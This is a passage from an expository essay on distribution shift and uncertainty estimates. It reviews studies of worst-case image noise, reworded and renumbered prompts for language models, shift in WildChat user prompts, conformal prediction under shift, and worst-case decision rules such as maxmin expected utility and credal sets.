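6. After training, draw new noise for the test images that the classifier labels correctly, and count how often the answer stays correct.

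Wang and colleagues tested ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on two collections of small photographs. The noise could change each colour value by up to 16/255, or about 6% of its range. They also ran AutoAttack, a suite of programs that search for harmful noise separately for each image.

| Noise | Answers that stay correct, CIFAR-10 | Answers that stay correct, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
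| Uniform | 97.2% | 95.2% |
| Gaussian | 95.3% | 92.3% |
| Learned worst noise | 76.3% | 53.2% |
| AutoAttack | 0% | 0% |

On Tiny ImageNet, Gaussian noise makes about one in thirteen correct answers wrong, but another distribution with the same budget makes nearly half of them wrong. A tester who tried only the usual distributions would have missed the larger effect.

The percentages count only images that the classifier labels correctly without noise, which can mislead when comparing models. Adversarial training raised ResNet18's score under learned noise on CIFAR-10 from 76.3% to 95.6%, but it lowered accuracy on clean images from 87.7% to 72.4%. The share of all images that the classifier labeled correctly both with and without noise rose only from about 67% to 69%. Most of the apparent gain comes from excluding the additional images that the adversarially trained model gets wrong even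 without noise.

### How conservative the estimate is

Wang and colleagues call their estimate conservative, meaning that it errs on the side of caution. This is true for a given set of distributions only if the search finds the true minimum over that set. If the search stops before it reaches the worst distribution, the estimate is too high and the model looks more robust than it is. They prove part of this in an appendix. Because a mixture with a limited number of components can't represent every distribution, even a perfect search among such mixtures can only err by overstating robustness.

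The paper's own comparison of four versions, here with seven components each, shows that the search also falls short within the mixtures it can represent:

| What the noise may depend on | Answers that stay correct, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Neither image nor label | 73.3% |
| Label | 64.9% |
| Image | 84.2% |
| Image and label | 76.3% |

The version that uses both image and label includes input-independent noise and label-only noise as special cases. The first case shows that its true minimum is at most 73.3%, and the second lowers that bound to 64.9%. The search stopped at 76.3%, so the main result is at least 11 percentage points too high. These figures don't support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that more dependence consistently gives more conservative values.

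Noise within the budget can push accuracy far below 64.9%. When they created noise directly at full size instead of enlarging it, the label-dependent version found a distribution under which only 36.9% of answers stayed correct. They left this variant out of the main experiments because its training was unstable and it would hardly work for larger images. In a small trial with three components, the score was also still falling well beyond the 50 passes through the data used in the main experiments, from 39% after 100 passes to 25% after 500.

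The 76.3% is therefore best read as an upper limit on worst-case robustness. It is enough to reject the classifier for a task where 90% of answers must survive any noise within the budget, because fewer survive the noise already found, but it can't show that a classifier is robust enough.

A user is unlikely to encounter the learned noise itself, because it depends on the image's true label and on features inside the classifier, and a faulty sensor has access to neither. Noise that is independent of the image is more realistic, since a smudged lens adds a similar pattern to every picture, but the smudge would still need to have, by chance, a shape that is especially bad for this classifier.

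Ordinary damage can still be worse than the learned noise. On Tiny ImageNet, 33.8% of correct answers stayed correct under mild motion blur, compared with 53.2% under the learned noise. Blur can change a pixel at the edge of an object by far more than 16/255 (about 6%), the limit on the learned noise, so many blurred images probably fall outside that limit. A model used with a shaky camera therefore needs to be tested on blur, even after a careful search of the noise within the limit.

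### Rewording the question

For language models, the closest equivalent of noise is a change of wording that leaves the question the same. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters on 500 problems from each of three benchmarks: GSM8K (school arithmetic), MMLU (multiple-choice questions) and MATH-Hard (harder mathematics). One language model rewrote every problem in several ways, for example as a story, as a polite request or from a farmer's point of view. A second model discarded rewordings that changed the answer, and a third marked the tested models' answers.

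For each of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, Thakur and colleagues measured the share of problems that the model solved under every phrasing and the share it solved under at least one. These shares differed by 74.7 percentage points on average. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, scored 93.4% on GSM8K in the original wording, but it solved only 38.2% of the problems under every phrasing and 99.2% under at least one. They conclude that a score based on one phrasing is not a stable estimate of what a model can do.

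Part of such a gap can be due to chance. Suppose a model has a 98% chance of answering each of 20 phrasings of a question correctly, independently of the others. It is almost certain to get at least one right, but the probability that it gets all 20 right is 0.98²⁰, or 67%. The gap between these two probabilities is 33 points, even though no phrasing is harder than the others. At 95% accuracy, the gap would be 64 points.

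The same calculation can be applied to Phi-4. The study reports an average of 20.2 rewordings per problem in one place and roughly 13 in another. If Phi-4 had a 93.4% chance of answering each phrasing correctly, independently of the others, it would answer every phrasing correctly for 38% of problems with the original and 13 rewordings, and for 24% with the original and 20. Its actual score of 38.2% is about the same as the first figure and above the second. Real errors are not independent, because models tend to fail hard problems in many phrasings, and this narrows the gap between accuracy on a single phrasing and accuracy across all of them.

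Chance here means that any small edit can tip a close decision either way, even if no type of wording is worse than another. It doesn't mean that the models give different answers when a question is repeated, since they ran at a setting that removes this variation.

The upper end of the range is even less informative. Thakur and colleagues see "hidden capability" when a model solves a problem under at least one phrasing. The models did so on 89.6% to 97.0% of MMLU problems, but this is weak evidence, because random guessing among four options gets at least one of 20 attempts right 99.7% of the time. Thakur and colleagues also find that strong models lose more from rewording than they gain, while weak models often gain more than they lose. But a model that starts at 93.4% can gain at most 6.6 points and lose up to 93.4, so we should expect much of this pattern even if wording affects all models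 in the same way.

Other results do suggest that wording has a real effect. Breaking a problem into a series of smaller questions eliminated 48.9% of correct answers, while adding whitespace eliminated only 11.7%. The types of rewording that did the most damage were also largely the same across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.77 between pairs of models. Errors unrelated to the type of rewording would not produce such a correlation.

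Faulty rewordings could make a model look less reliable than it is. If 2% of the rewordings had accidentally changed the problem, a perfect model would pass all 20 only 67% of the time. Thakur and colleagues did not have people check the rewordings or the marking, and they call this the most important open question about their exact numbers. In their main example, a problem about the thickness of four books was broken into smaller questions, and Phi-4 replied that it had too little information. The abridged version in the paper contains none of the measurements, and if the full version lacked them too, Phi-4 was right.

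Using other models to write, check and mark the rewordings reduced the average gap from 74.7 points to between 60 and 62. The ranking of models by fragility hardly changed, so the comparison between models is more reliable than the size of the gap.

Testing more rewordings also exposes more problems whose result depends on the wording. Of the problems whose result changed under at least one rewording in the full set, a single rewording revealed 30%, five revealed 74% and ten revealed 93%. The share of problems a model solves under every phrasing can fall but not rise as testers add phrasings, so two such figures are comparable only if the tests used similar numbers and types of rewording.

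The worst case in this study, 38.2% accuracy, assumes that people ask each problem in whichever phrasing the model gets wrong. To do that consistently, a user would need to know the model's errors in advance. But a user can easily have a habitual style, such as always splitting a problem into small questions. The lowest average accuracy in any one style is therefore a more realistic worst case, provided that someone has checked the rewordings.

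The model's own confidence gives such a user limited protection. Rewording broke 18.5% of the answers to which the models had assigned an average word-by-word probability of at least 95%, and 38.1% of those in the lowest-confidence group, below 85%. Confidence measured on one phrasing is therefore some guide to reliability on others, but it doesn't give a usable error rate for them.

### New numbers in the same problem

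Users also ask the same kind of question with different numbers. Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026), in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, built a program that turns a word problem into a formula, replaces the problem's numbers with other small ones, and recalculates the answer. For example, 6 apples at 2 euros each might become 7 apples at 3 euros each. Because the new answer comes from the formula, the test does not need a language model to decide whether the old answer still applies.

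Three larger open models lost between 12.2 and 25.8 percentage points on the altered GSM8K problems. On MAWPS and MultiArith, two collections of shorter and more regular problems, accuracy mostly stayed near or above 98%. The altered problems came from ones a model had already solved, which by itself produces some decline. If a model has a 90% chance of solving each problem of a certain kind, it will solve about 90% of the new versions of the problems it got right, an apparent loss of 10 points. The larger losses are harder to explain this way.

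Here the set consists of problems that use the same formula with different small numbers. Any shopper could produce such a problem, and the reported figure is an average over many of them, so users could plausibly experience it. Unlike the figure for solving every phrasing, it doesn't assume that someone selects the version on which the model fails.

### Averages over many subjects

A benchmark such as MMLU covers many subjects, and its average depends on how many questions each subject has. In the two-group example, the developer knew which cases were routine and which were hard. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, look for such groups automatically. They put two questions in the same group if a model's predicted probabilities for the answers are similar, so each model can divide a benchmark differently. They then use a metric called HARMONY to judge whether the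 average represents the groups:

mass of group i = share of group i × e^(−((accuracy in group i − average accuracy) / b)²), rescaled so that the masses add up to 1

HARMONY = −(sum of mass × log mass over all groups) / log(number of groups)

The scale b is based on how much accuracy typically varies between the groups. A group whose accuracy is far from the average gets little mass. HARMONY is 1 if all groups have equal mass and close to 0 if one group has nearly all of it.

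HARMONY is 0.39 for the two-group example, where the accuracies are 98% and 80%. If the classifier were equally accurate in both groups, the average would represent both perfectly, but HARMONY would be only 0.72 because it also penalizes unequal group sizes, and 80% of the cases are routine.

The opposite error, a high HARMONY value despite large differences between groups, is more serious. If the two groups were equally large, their accuracies would be equally far from the average, so both groups would have the same mass and HARMONY would be 1, whether the accuracies were 98% and 80% or 100% and 0%. Such exact cancellation is less likely with many groups, but doubling all the differences still usually leaves the metric unchanged, because b grows with them. Uzunoğlu and colleagues explain that HARMONY describes how performance is distributed, not how large the differences are.

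Researchers calculated the HARMONY metric for 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 models and found large differences between benchmarks. They then removed questions that were very similar to others. Accuracy stayed fairly stable on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts, but often changed by a statistically significant amount on PubMedQA, which asks about medical research. However, their formula removes more questions when HARMONY is lower (about 7% at 0.9 and 30% at 0.4), so part of the contrast may come from the amount removed.

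Average accuracy can also hide changes during training. For two versions of the language model OLMo 2, HARMONY dipped at first and then rose with further training, while average accuracy changed only slightly.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues say that HARMONY measures how well an average represents the benchmark's own groups, and that it doesn't measure robustness to shifts from outside. The implied set of task distributions contains other mixes of these groups, but HARMONY doesn't report accuracy on the worst mix, which is the accuracy in the weakest group. A user whose questions all fall in that group would get that accuracy. A hospital that asks only medical questions could be such a user, and it would learn more from the accuracies by group, which Uzunoğlu and colleagues also recommend examining, than from HARMONY.

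### Shifts in real user prompts

In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) used changes that had already happened in real requests, unlike the tests described so far, which used changes invented by researchers or their programs. Their data came from WildChat, a collection of a million requests that people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. They divided the English requests by time, by region and by type of user, based on when people had started using the service and how much they used it.

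One study used 192 pairs of training and test data, such as training requests from Tokyo and test requests from California. The researchers trained three base models on 27 datasets each, producing 81 models. Each test compared a model with one trained on requests from the same period, user group or region as the test data. GPT-4o, a language model, compared the two models' responses to 100 requests and, for each request, chose the better response or declared a tie.

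The researchers measured the shift in several ways, including with MAUVE, a score for how similar two collections of text are. Random samples from all of WildChat had an average MAUVE of 0.96, where 1 means no measurable difference.

| Shift between training and test | Average MAUVE | Comparisons lost to the rival | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later period | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Different user group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
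| Different region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Seegmiller and Preum summarize these results as a 73% average loss, which is the average share of comparisons that the models lost, not a fall in accuracy. Two equally good models would beat each other about equally often, so losing 44% of comparisons and winning 37% is only a small disadvantage. Losing 88% and winning 1% shows a consistent disadvantage, but not how much worse the losing responses were, because a slightly inferior response counts as the same loss as a useless one.

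The size of the measured shift was a poor predictor of lost performance. According to MAUVE, texts differed least between user groups and most between regions, yet the models lost performance almost as often across user groups as across regions. For shifts over time, however, longer delays between training and testing brought both larger shifts and more frequent losses. An analyst who used the results over time to set a radius in MAUVE would badly underestimate the effect of a new user group.

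The design may explain some of this. In the tests over time, the comparison model's training data covered everything up to the test period, including the earlier months used to train the other model. In the tests between user groups and regions, the two models had separate training data. Frequent users also often sent the same template with small changes, so when a comparison model was trained on their other requests, its training data may have included near-copies of the test requests. Comparing two models trained on different people within the same group could show how much of the 87% comes from the shift.

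Some of the regional difference may be due to language. Seegmiller and Preum meant to include only English requests, but one of their examples from Paris is in French.

Unlike the other sets of distributions, this one contains only shifts between groups of people who actually used a service. Its worst case is the worst of the 192 pairs, and a company could meet a similar shift if it trained a model on one region's requests and then sold it in another. Training on requests from many regions would probably reduce the losses. People's requests became longer and more detailed even within these 13 months, so the pairs can't cover every later change.

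### Choosing a prompt for the worst case

A developer who can't retrain a language model can still choose the instructions that accompany each user's question. Robust prompt selection applies the rule of robust training to this choice. The developer lists candidate prompts and plausible groups of questions, then picks the prompt with the lowest error rate on its worst group. As with the two classifiers compared earlier, the chosen prompt may do slightly worse than another on the usual mix of questions.

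The uncertainty set contains every mix of the listed groups. If a company's assistant answers questions about invoices and complaints and does worse on complaints, the worst case is a user who only asks about complaints. Guarding against the worst mix is therefore a realistic precaution if the groups come from real records, but it doesn't protect against a kind of question that nobody listed.

Choosing among many prompts also makes the chosen prompt look better than it is. If 50 prompts all have a true accuracy of 80% and the developer tests each on 100 questions, the highest score will be about 89%. The problem is worse when the developer chooses the prompt by its accuracy on the weakest group, because each group contains fewer questions than the whole test.

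Published comparisons can also have too little data. Thakur and colleagues tested two programs that search for good prompts, DSPy and GEPA, with the language model Llama 3.1 8B on 15 arithmetic problems. Accuracy was 93.3% with one and 60.0% with the other, a difference of only five problems. A developer should test the chosen prompt on new questions from every group before relying on its error rates.

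## Is robustness required for valid uncertainty estimates?

Tests with added noise, reworded questions and new mixes of cases show how much an error rate can change. It is tempting to conclude that an estimate isn't valid at all unless it survives such changes. The argument has four steps:

1. An uncertainty estimate is valid for a use only if its stated rate holds in that use.
2. The deployment distribution differs from the reference distribution.
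3. The user knows only a set of distributions that contains the deployment distribution.
4. So the stated rate must hold under every distribution in the set.

Step 1 is a definition. Steps 2 and 3 are empirical claims, which can be true for one hospital and false for another. Step 4 doesn't follow from the other three, which imply only that the rate must hold under the one distribution the user will encounter.

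Suppose a clinic uses the 90% prediction sets from the earlier example, which cover 96% of routine cases and 66% of hard ones. The clinic doesn't know its own mix, but 20% of its cases are hard, so the sets cover 90% of its cases and are valid there. At an even mix, they would have covered only 81%. The clinic was lucky, because it had no good reason to rely on the sets. Step 4 follows only if we add that users need a guarantee that holds in the worst case, not just on average. This worst-case requirement is a decision rule for choosing when the right distribution is unknown.

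The conclusion also can't apply to exact rates. If a classifier's error rate is 5.6% under one distribution and 11% under another, no single figure is right for both. A bound such as "at most 12% errors" or "at least 90% coverage" can hold for both, but it will be loose under the easier distribution.

Step 2 is often true, and the difference can be harmful. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) predicted how the number of Democratic votes in each American county changed between the presidential elections of 2016 and 2020. Conformal intervals built from 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone, with a 90% target, covered the true change in only 74.3% of the 1,957 other counties. But some differences do no harm, such as the one between Boston and Singapore in the experiment with vehicle positions, and coverage can rise if outcomes become less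 noisy. The argument therefore needs only the weaker premise that the user can't rule out a harmful difference.

### Validity under stated assumptions

A statistician could reject step 1 and say that validity is always relative to stated assumptions. The statement "if the cases are exchangeable, these sets have at least 90% coverage" is a theorem, and it stays true when the data shift. On this view, the estimate is still valid but no longer applies.

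Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann (2022) make a similar distinction between internal and external validity in *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference*. A statistical statement is internally valid if it is correct for the distribution that produced the data. External validity concerns a different distribution. Epic's original accuracy figures for its sepsis model may have been internally valid for three sites and one definition of sepsis, but they were far too high for the University of Michigan's hospital.

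The distinction is useful because the two failures have different remedies. The analyst has to correct the calculation if an estimate is internally invalid, whereas the user of a valid but inapplicable estimate needs local data or a method with weaker assumptions.

A defender of robustness can reply that people act on the stated coverage rate, not on the theorem behind it. A hospital that reads "90% coverage" will plan for 10% misses, but if the theorem's condition is false, the hospital can't use the theorem to predict how many misses to expect. This is a good reason not to publish a percentage on its own. But robust guarantees also hold only if the shift stays within a specified radius. Because this condition is weaker but can still fail, the disagreement about the word "valid" matters less than whether users can tell if the condition is true.

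### Reweighting for a known covariate shift

Step 3 is false when the user knows the deployment distribution well enough to correct for the shift. In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) weight each held-out score by the frequency of that case's inputs in deployment divided by their frequency in the reference distribution. At an even mix in the two-group example, each hard case has a weight of 2.5 and each routine case 0.625. The threshold is then the weighted 90% quantile of the scores, with the new case's weight placed on an infinitely high score.

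Coverage is at least 90% under three conditions:

- The probability of each outcome given the inputs hasn't changed.
- The weights are correct, apart from a common factor.
- Every kind of input in deployment also occurs in the reference distribution.

Within these conditions the shift can be of any size, and the user needs no radius.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise that aircraft wing sections make in a wind tunnel. In each of 5,000 trials, they resampled the test cases so that some inputs became more common. Ordinary 90% intervals covered 90.2% of cases before the shift and 82.2% after it. Reweighting raised coverage to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated ones. To estimate the weights, they trained a classifier to distinguish new inputs from old ones. If the classifier gives an input a probability p of being new, its weight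 is p/(1 − p).

Reweighting also makes the threshold less precise. A common formula for the effective number of cases is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size for the 1,000 cases in the two-group example at an even mix is 1,000² / 1,562.5 = 640. In the experiment, coverage varied more from trial to trial after reweighting, and the smaller effective sample size fully explained the difference.

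The experiment doesn't test the most doubtful condition, because resampling by inputs leaves the outcomes for each input unchanged. Unlabelled data from a new hospital can't be used to test it either. Barber and colleagues point out that a reweighted set may lose its guarantee even without a shift if the estimated weights are wrong.

The method therefore replaces the set of plausible distributions with a single distribution, and the user needs a reason to trust it. A clinic may have a good reason, for instance, if it has counted its routine and hard cases and treats the same diseases in the same way. Requiring coverage at every other mix of cases would then only make the prediction sets larger.

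### Small departures from exchangeability

Barber and colleagues ask how much coverage a conformal method can lose when exchangeability is only roughly true. The user chooses a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 for each held-out case before seeing the data, with higher weights for cases that are probably more like the new one. Whatever distribution the data come from,

loss of coverage ≤ (w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ) / (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ)

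Here dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distribution of the whole sequence and its distribution after case i and the new case swap places. If the cases are exchangeable, every dᵢ is zero and the weights cause no loss of coverage.

The bound can be very loose. If the cases are independent and the total variation distance between the distributions of the new case and case i is t, then dᵢ is at most 2t − t². Moving from 20% to 50% hard cases gives t = 0.3, so dᵢ can be as high as 0.51. The bound then guarantees only 39% coverage for a 90% set, whereas the actual coverage in the example is 81%. A sharper version compares the scores instead of the full cases, so changes that don't affect the scores don't loosen the bound.

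The bound is more useful when change is gradual. Suppose the distribution moves by at most ε in total variation from one case to the next, and each step back in time multiplies the weight by r. The loss of coverage is then at most 2ε/(1 − r). With ε = 0.0001 and r = 0.99, that is 2 percentage points. If the distribution changed suddenly k cases ago and has been stable since, the loss is at most rᵏ. For the same r, that is 37 points after 100 cases and 5 points after 300.

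Barber and colleagues tested 90% prediction intervals on records of electricity transfers between two Australian states in the late 1990s, which contain a real shift. Ordinary intervals covered 85.2% of the outcomes. Giving recent cases more weight when setting the threshold raised coverage to 89.0%. Giving them more weight when fitting the model as well raised it to 89.3%, with intervals about 7% narrower than the ordinary ones. When the researchers shuffled the records, the ordinary intervals covered 89.9%, so the order of the data seems to explain the lost coverage.

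The inequality always holds, but its right-hand side depends on a case that hasn't arrived yet, so nobody can compute it from past data. Using the inequality requires assuming a limit on the drift, such as the ε above. That limit defines a set of plausible distributions, so the user returns to step 3 with a smaller set. Choosing very low weights doesn't solve this, because if every weight is zero, the loss of coverage is zero but the interval contains every number.

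### Recalibration as outcomes arrive

Some users learn the true outcome soon after each prediction and can correct the prediction sets as they go. In the method that Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, propose, the user aims for a miss rate α but works with a rate αₜ that changes after every case:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the set missed the outcome and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger. Each success raises the working rate by 0.0005, so nine successes cancel one miss. If the working rate falls below zero, the next set includes every outcome and can't miss.

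Because the working rate always stays between −γ and 1 + γ, the misses and successes must nearly balance in the long run. After T predictions,

|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

where α₁ is the starting value. This needs no assumption about the data, which could even come from an opponent who tries to cause misses. With the numbers above and a start at 0.1, the right-hand side is 181/T. After 10,000 predictions, the share of misses is within 1.8 percentage points of the target. But for 250 predictions, about a year of trading days, the limit is 72 points, which is no use to anyone.

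Results can be much better than the bound guarantees. Gibbs and Candès used the adaptive method to predict the daily volatility of share prices, and average coverage over two-year windows stayed close to 90%. This held even for the American mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, when coverage from a method with a fixed miss rate fell far short. They plotted results for four of the twelve companies, chosen because the fixed method clearly failed on them, and report that the adaptive method performed well on all twelve.

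This guarantee is robust to every possible shift, but it covers only the long-run share of misses, not the next case. A useless procedure can also satisfy it. For example, a procedure that includes every outcome nine times out of ten, and no outcome the tenth time, is right exactly 90% of the time. In a later paper, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, Gibbs and Candès (2023) discuss a similar criticism, that good coverage may come from sets that are alternately too small and too large. They also note that the best step size depends on how fast the distribution changes, which the user doesn't know. Their newer method runs several step sizes side by side and favours those that have worked best recently.

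Recalibration can't work if outcomes never arrive, and it reacts too late if they arrive slowly. An engineer who estimates the chance that a dam will fail can't wait for a hundred failures. For frequent predictions with quick outcomes, such as tomorrow's electricity demand, recalibration is an alternative to a worst-case set, provided that a run of early misses does no lasting damage. It doesn't require the user to guess in advance how far the data will shift.

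### Averaging over shifts

Someone who knows only a set of plausible distributions may still think that some are more likely than others. A Bayesian gives each a prior probability and averages over them. Suppose a vendor thinks that a new clinic is equally likely to have 20%, 35% or 50% hard cases. The 90% sets would then cover 90%, 85.5% or 81% of cases, an average of 85.5%. To restore 90% on average, the vendor has to raise the threshold until the sets cover 90% when 35% of cases are hard. A worst-case guarantee requires 90% coverage when 50% are hard.

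Averaging makes sense for a vendor that serves hundreds of clinics and cares about the total number of misses, provided the prior is about right. It is less useful to a clinic with 50% hard cases, which gets less than 90% coverage year after year. The same sets can therefore have a valid coverage rate for the vendor but not for the clinic. The prior is also hard to justify, and results on Bayesian brittleness show how much conclusions can depend on it in extreme cases.

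Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann avoid a prior on particular shifts by treating the shift itself as random. In their model, the data come from a randomly disturbed version of the target population. Imagine dividing all possible cases into many equally common kinds and then multiplying the frequency of each kind by a random factor. The factors average 1 and follow no pattern. The sample average is then still right on average, but its variance is

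δ² × variance of a single case / n

where δ² ranges from 1 (no shift) to n (a shift so strong that all the cases are of one kind). The 95% interval becomes

estimate ± 1.96 × δ × standard deviation / √n

In a simulation with δ = 2, the usual formula understated the variance by a factor of about four.

Analysts can estimate δ from data in two ways. They can calculate the same quantity by several methods that ought to agree, and see how much more the results differ than sampling error would explain. Or they can use facts about the target population, such as its average age and income, and measure how many standard errors the sample is from each. The estimate of δ² is then the average of the squares of those distances. If four sample averages are off by 1, 2, 3 and 4 standard errors, δ² is (1 + 4 + 9 + 16)/4 = 7.5 and δ is about 2.7. For the classifier with an error rate of 5.6%, the interval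 would widen from 4.2–7.0% to 1.7–9.5%.

The formulas for random and worst-case shifts imply that, with 101 kinds of case, a random shift typically changes an average by only a tenth as much as the worst small shift of the same chi-square size. This is because most of the changes in a random shift cancel out, while a worst-case shift changes every frequency in the harmful direction.

The 95% guarantee holds approximately, for large samples and when there are many methods or known averages to compare. It is also an average over many random shifts, so it doesn't apply to any particular one. The model fails when the shift has a pattern. An even mix of routine and hard cases has an error rate of 11%, which is still outside the wider interval. If the analyst used the share of hard cases as the only known average, the interval would extend 34 points either side of the estimate, because the sample's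 20% is about 24 standard errors from 50%. The model assumes equally strong disturbances in all directions, so one large, specific shift widens the interval as if everything had changed. Comparing methods can instead make the interval too narrow, because methods that share an error can agree closely and make δ look small.

### Maxmin expected utility

People often plan for the worst distribution instead of an average one. Economists usually illustrate this with an example by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 balls that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black. But when yellow is added as a winning color to both bets, many of the same people prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". No single probability for black fits both choices, because the first implies that it is below 1/3 and the second that it is above 1/3.

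The pattern makes sense for someone who looks at the worst case. Red is known to win with probability 1/3, while black could have a probability of 0. "Black or yellow" is known to win with probability 2/3, while "red or yellow" could have a probability as low as 1/3. Fan, Hong and Zhang (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Selection of the Best*, recount that Ellsberg argued in 1961 that this caution might appeal to a conservative person. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler formalized it. In their theory, a person considers several prior distributions and picks the action whose lowest expected utility across them is highest, a rule called maxmin expected utility.

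This answers the objection that worst-case reasoning is irrational, but it doesn't show that such reasoning is required. Someone who thinks black and yellow are equally likely can reasonably be indifferent between the bets in each pair. Fan and colleagues use the worst case, but they call Bayesian averaging equally important and advise decision-makers to look at both.

Their application shows that the worst case is a natural choice when the set of plausible distributions is small and each one fits the data. They scheduled operations at a large Chinese hospital, where no surgeon had performed more than 138 operations of the relevant type in 2014. Statistical tests could not rule out either of two common families of distributions for the length of an operation. A schedule chosen for the worse of the plausible distributions had significantly lower costs than schedules from other widely used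 methods.

Maxmin expected utility is a rule for choosing actions, so it supports step 4 only for people who have already decided to act on the worst case. A person can plan cautiously for a range of error rates without calling any estimate in that range invalid.

### Credal sets

A credal set is a set of probability distributions that represents someone's beliefs. A forecaster with little evidence can say that the chance of rain is between 20% and 60%, and the width of the range shows how little the forecaster knows. The forecaster can then use Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule to choose an action.

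In October 2026, Löhr, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, proposed a way to compute such a set for each prediction of a neural network. The network finds training cases similar to the new one, and closer cases count for more. Their outcomes give a best estimate, and the credal set is based on all distributions p with

KL(best estimate, p) ≤ log(1/a) / amount of similar evidence

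where a is a plausibility level between 0 and 1. Suppose similar cases point to an 80% chance of illness and a is 0.1. If the evidence amounts to 100 cases, the chance can be anywhere from 71% to 88%. If it amounts to 5 cases, the range is 33% to 99%. The method then chooses the prediction that does best under the worst distribution in the set, counting only losses above a threshold. Löhr and colleagues report that it reliably avoided catastrophic decisions, including under shift, at little cost in average performance.

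This method sets a separate radius for each case, which improves on using a single radius for a whole population. The range is wide for a patient unlike any in the training data and narrow for a typical patient. But the method measures evidence by how similar a patient's inputs are to the training data, so it responds to a covariate shift but not to a change in outcomes. If a hospital starts to count milder illness as sepsis, its patients' inputs will still resemble the training data, and the range will stay narrow around an estimate that is now wrong.

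### Unrestricted shift

If every distribution is plausible, a prediction set can hardly be both valid and useful. If the set for some input leaves out a possible outcome, one of the allowed distributions produces that input and outcome every time, so coverage under it is zero. Only a set containing all possible outcomes is safe, apart from tricks such as a set that is empty at random one time in ten and otherwise contains everything, which still gives 90% coverage. Barber and colleagues likewise conclude that no method, including their own, can guarantee coverage for a new case that bears no resemblance to the data unless the user adds assumptions.

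Allowing only covariate shifts doesn't help much. A covariate shift can concentrate all the cases on a narrow range of inputs, for example patients of almost the same age and blood pressure. Coverage under every such shift therefore requires 90% coverage at practically every input value. Tibshirani and colleagues cite proofs that when inputs vary continuously, a method that achieves this for every possible data distribution must produce intervals of infinite expected length. Such a method would need enough data at each of infinitely many values. Coverage within each of a few large groups, such as routine and hard cases, is achievable because a developer can compute a separate threshold for each group.

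These results rule out step 4 for a user who knows nothing about the shift. Supporters of robust methods can accept this because they require the rate to hold only under plausible distributions, but they then have to specify which distributions are plausible.

### The choice of radius

As noted earlier, a radius for shift needs evidence from outside the test data. A test set with 20% hard cases is just as likely to turn up whether the next clinic has 20% hard cases or 90%. Yet the radius can decide the result almost by itself. Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann give an interval for the mean of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, which allows for any shift within a Kullback–Leibler radius ρ:

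sample average ± (1.96/√n + √(2ρ))

With 10,000 cases, sampling error contributes only 0.02 to the interval's half-width. The full interval is ± 0.16 with a radius of 0.01 and ± 0.34 with a radius of 0.05, so two analysts with the same data could publish either, depending on the radius they choose.

The best reply is that every other approach except recalibration, which uses outcomes from the deployment itself, also needs outside evidence. Applying an ordinary interval to a new population amounts to assuming a radius of zero, which the data support no better than 0.05. Reweighting assumes that the outcomes for given inputs haven't changed, and averaging assumes a prior or a pattern for the shifts. A stated radius at least lets readers see what the analyst assumed.

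The reply shows that a radius is no worse than the alternatives, but the choice of a particular value still has to be justified. Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann, too, suggest comparing the radius with the differences between earlier data sets, but those differences can't justify a radius for a change that appears in none of the data sets.

### Natural shifts outside the set

Even a large radius can miss the shift that occurs. In slides for the talk *An Inductive Modeling of Distribution Shifts Enhances Trustworthy AI*, Liu (2025) questions whether the data that models meet in practice lie near their training data, as distributionally robust methods assume. Liu would rather study the actual shifts before choosing a method. In the slides' comparison of eight language models, which one was most stable depended on whether the test mainly changed the wording of the questions or how often each occurred.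 Mistral 7B was very stable at answering harmless questions but much less so at declining harmful ones.

A related problem in the WildChat study was that the measured size of a shift poorly predicted its harm. A ball just large enough to include the shifts between user groups would have excluded the shifts between regions, which were about as harmful.

Robust guarantees and ordinary estimates should be held to the same standard. A shift outside the set doesn't refute a robust guarantee, because the guarantee never applied to it. But the statistician defended ordinary estimates in the same way, and advocates of robustness replied that users need a rate that holds for the inputs they actually have.

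Robust methods have helped under some shifts that were not designed to suit them, including those in the newly collected photographs and the turning vehicles described earlier. For the vehicles, however, the most reliable prediction sets were larger than necessary, and the assumed limits roughly matched the size of the actual shift. The gains on electricity data came from giving recent cases more weight, without any worst-case set. These results support using robust methods when the kind and approximate size of the shift are known, but they are weak evidence that a radius chosen without that knowledge will help.

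### Sets that are too wide

A very large credal set can lead to worse decisions. Löhr and colleagues show that if their credal set contains every distribution, the decision no longer depends on the data. Suppose a weather service wants to minimize its logarithmic loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If it allows every distribution, the forecast with the smallest worst-case loss is a 50% chance of rain every day. In a desert town where it rains on 10% of days, this forecast has an average loss of 0.69, while a constant forecast of 10% has a loss of 0.33. The 50% forecast does better only if rain becomes far more common than it has ever been there.

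Wide prediction sets can also be valid but useless. A doctor who gets a list of forty possible diagnoses for every patient will probably stop reading the lists, even if 99% of them include the right diagnosis.

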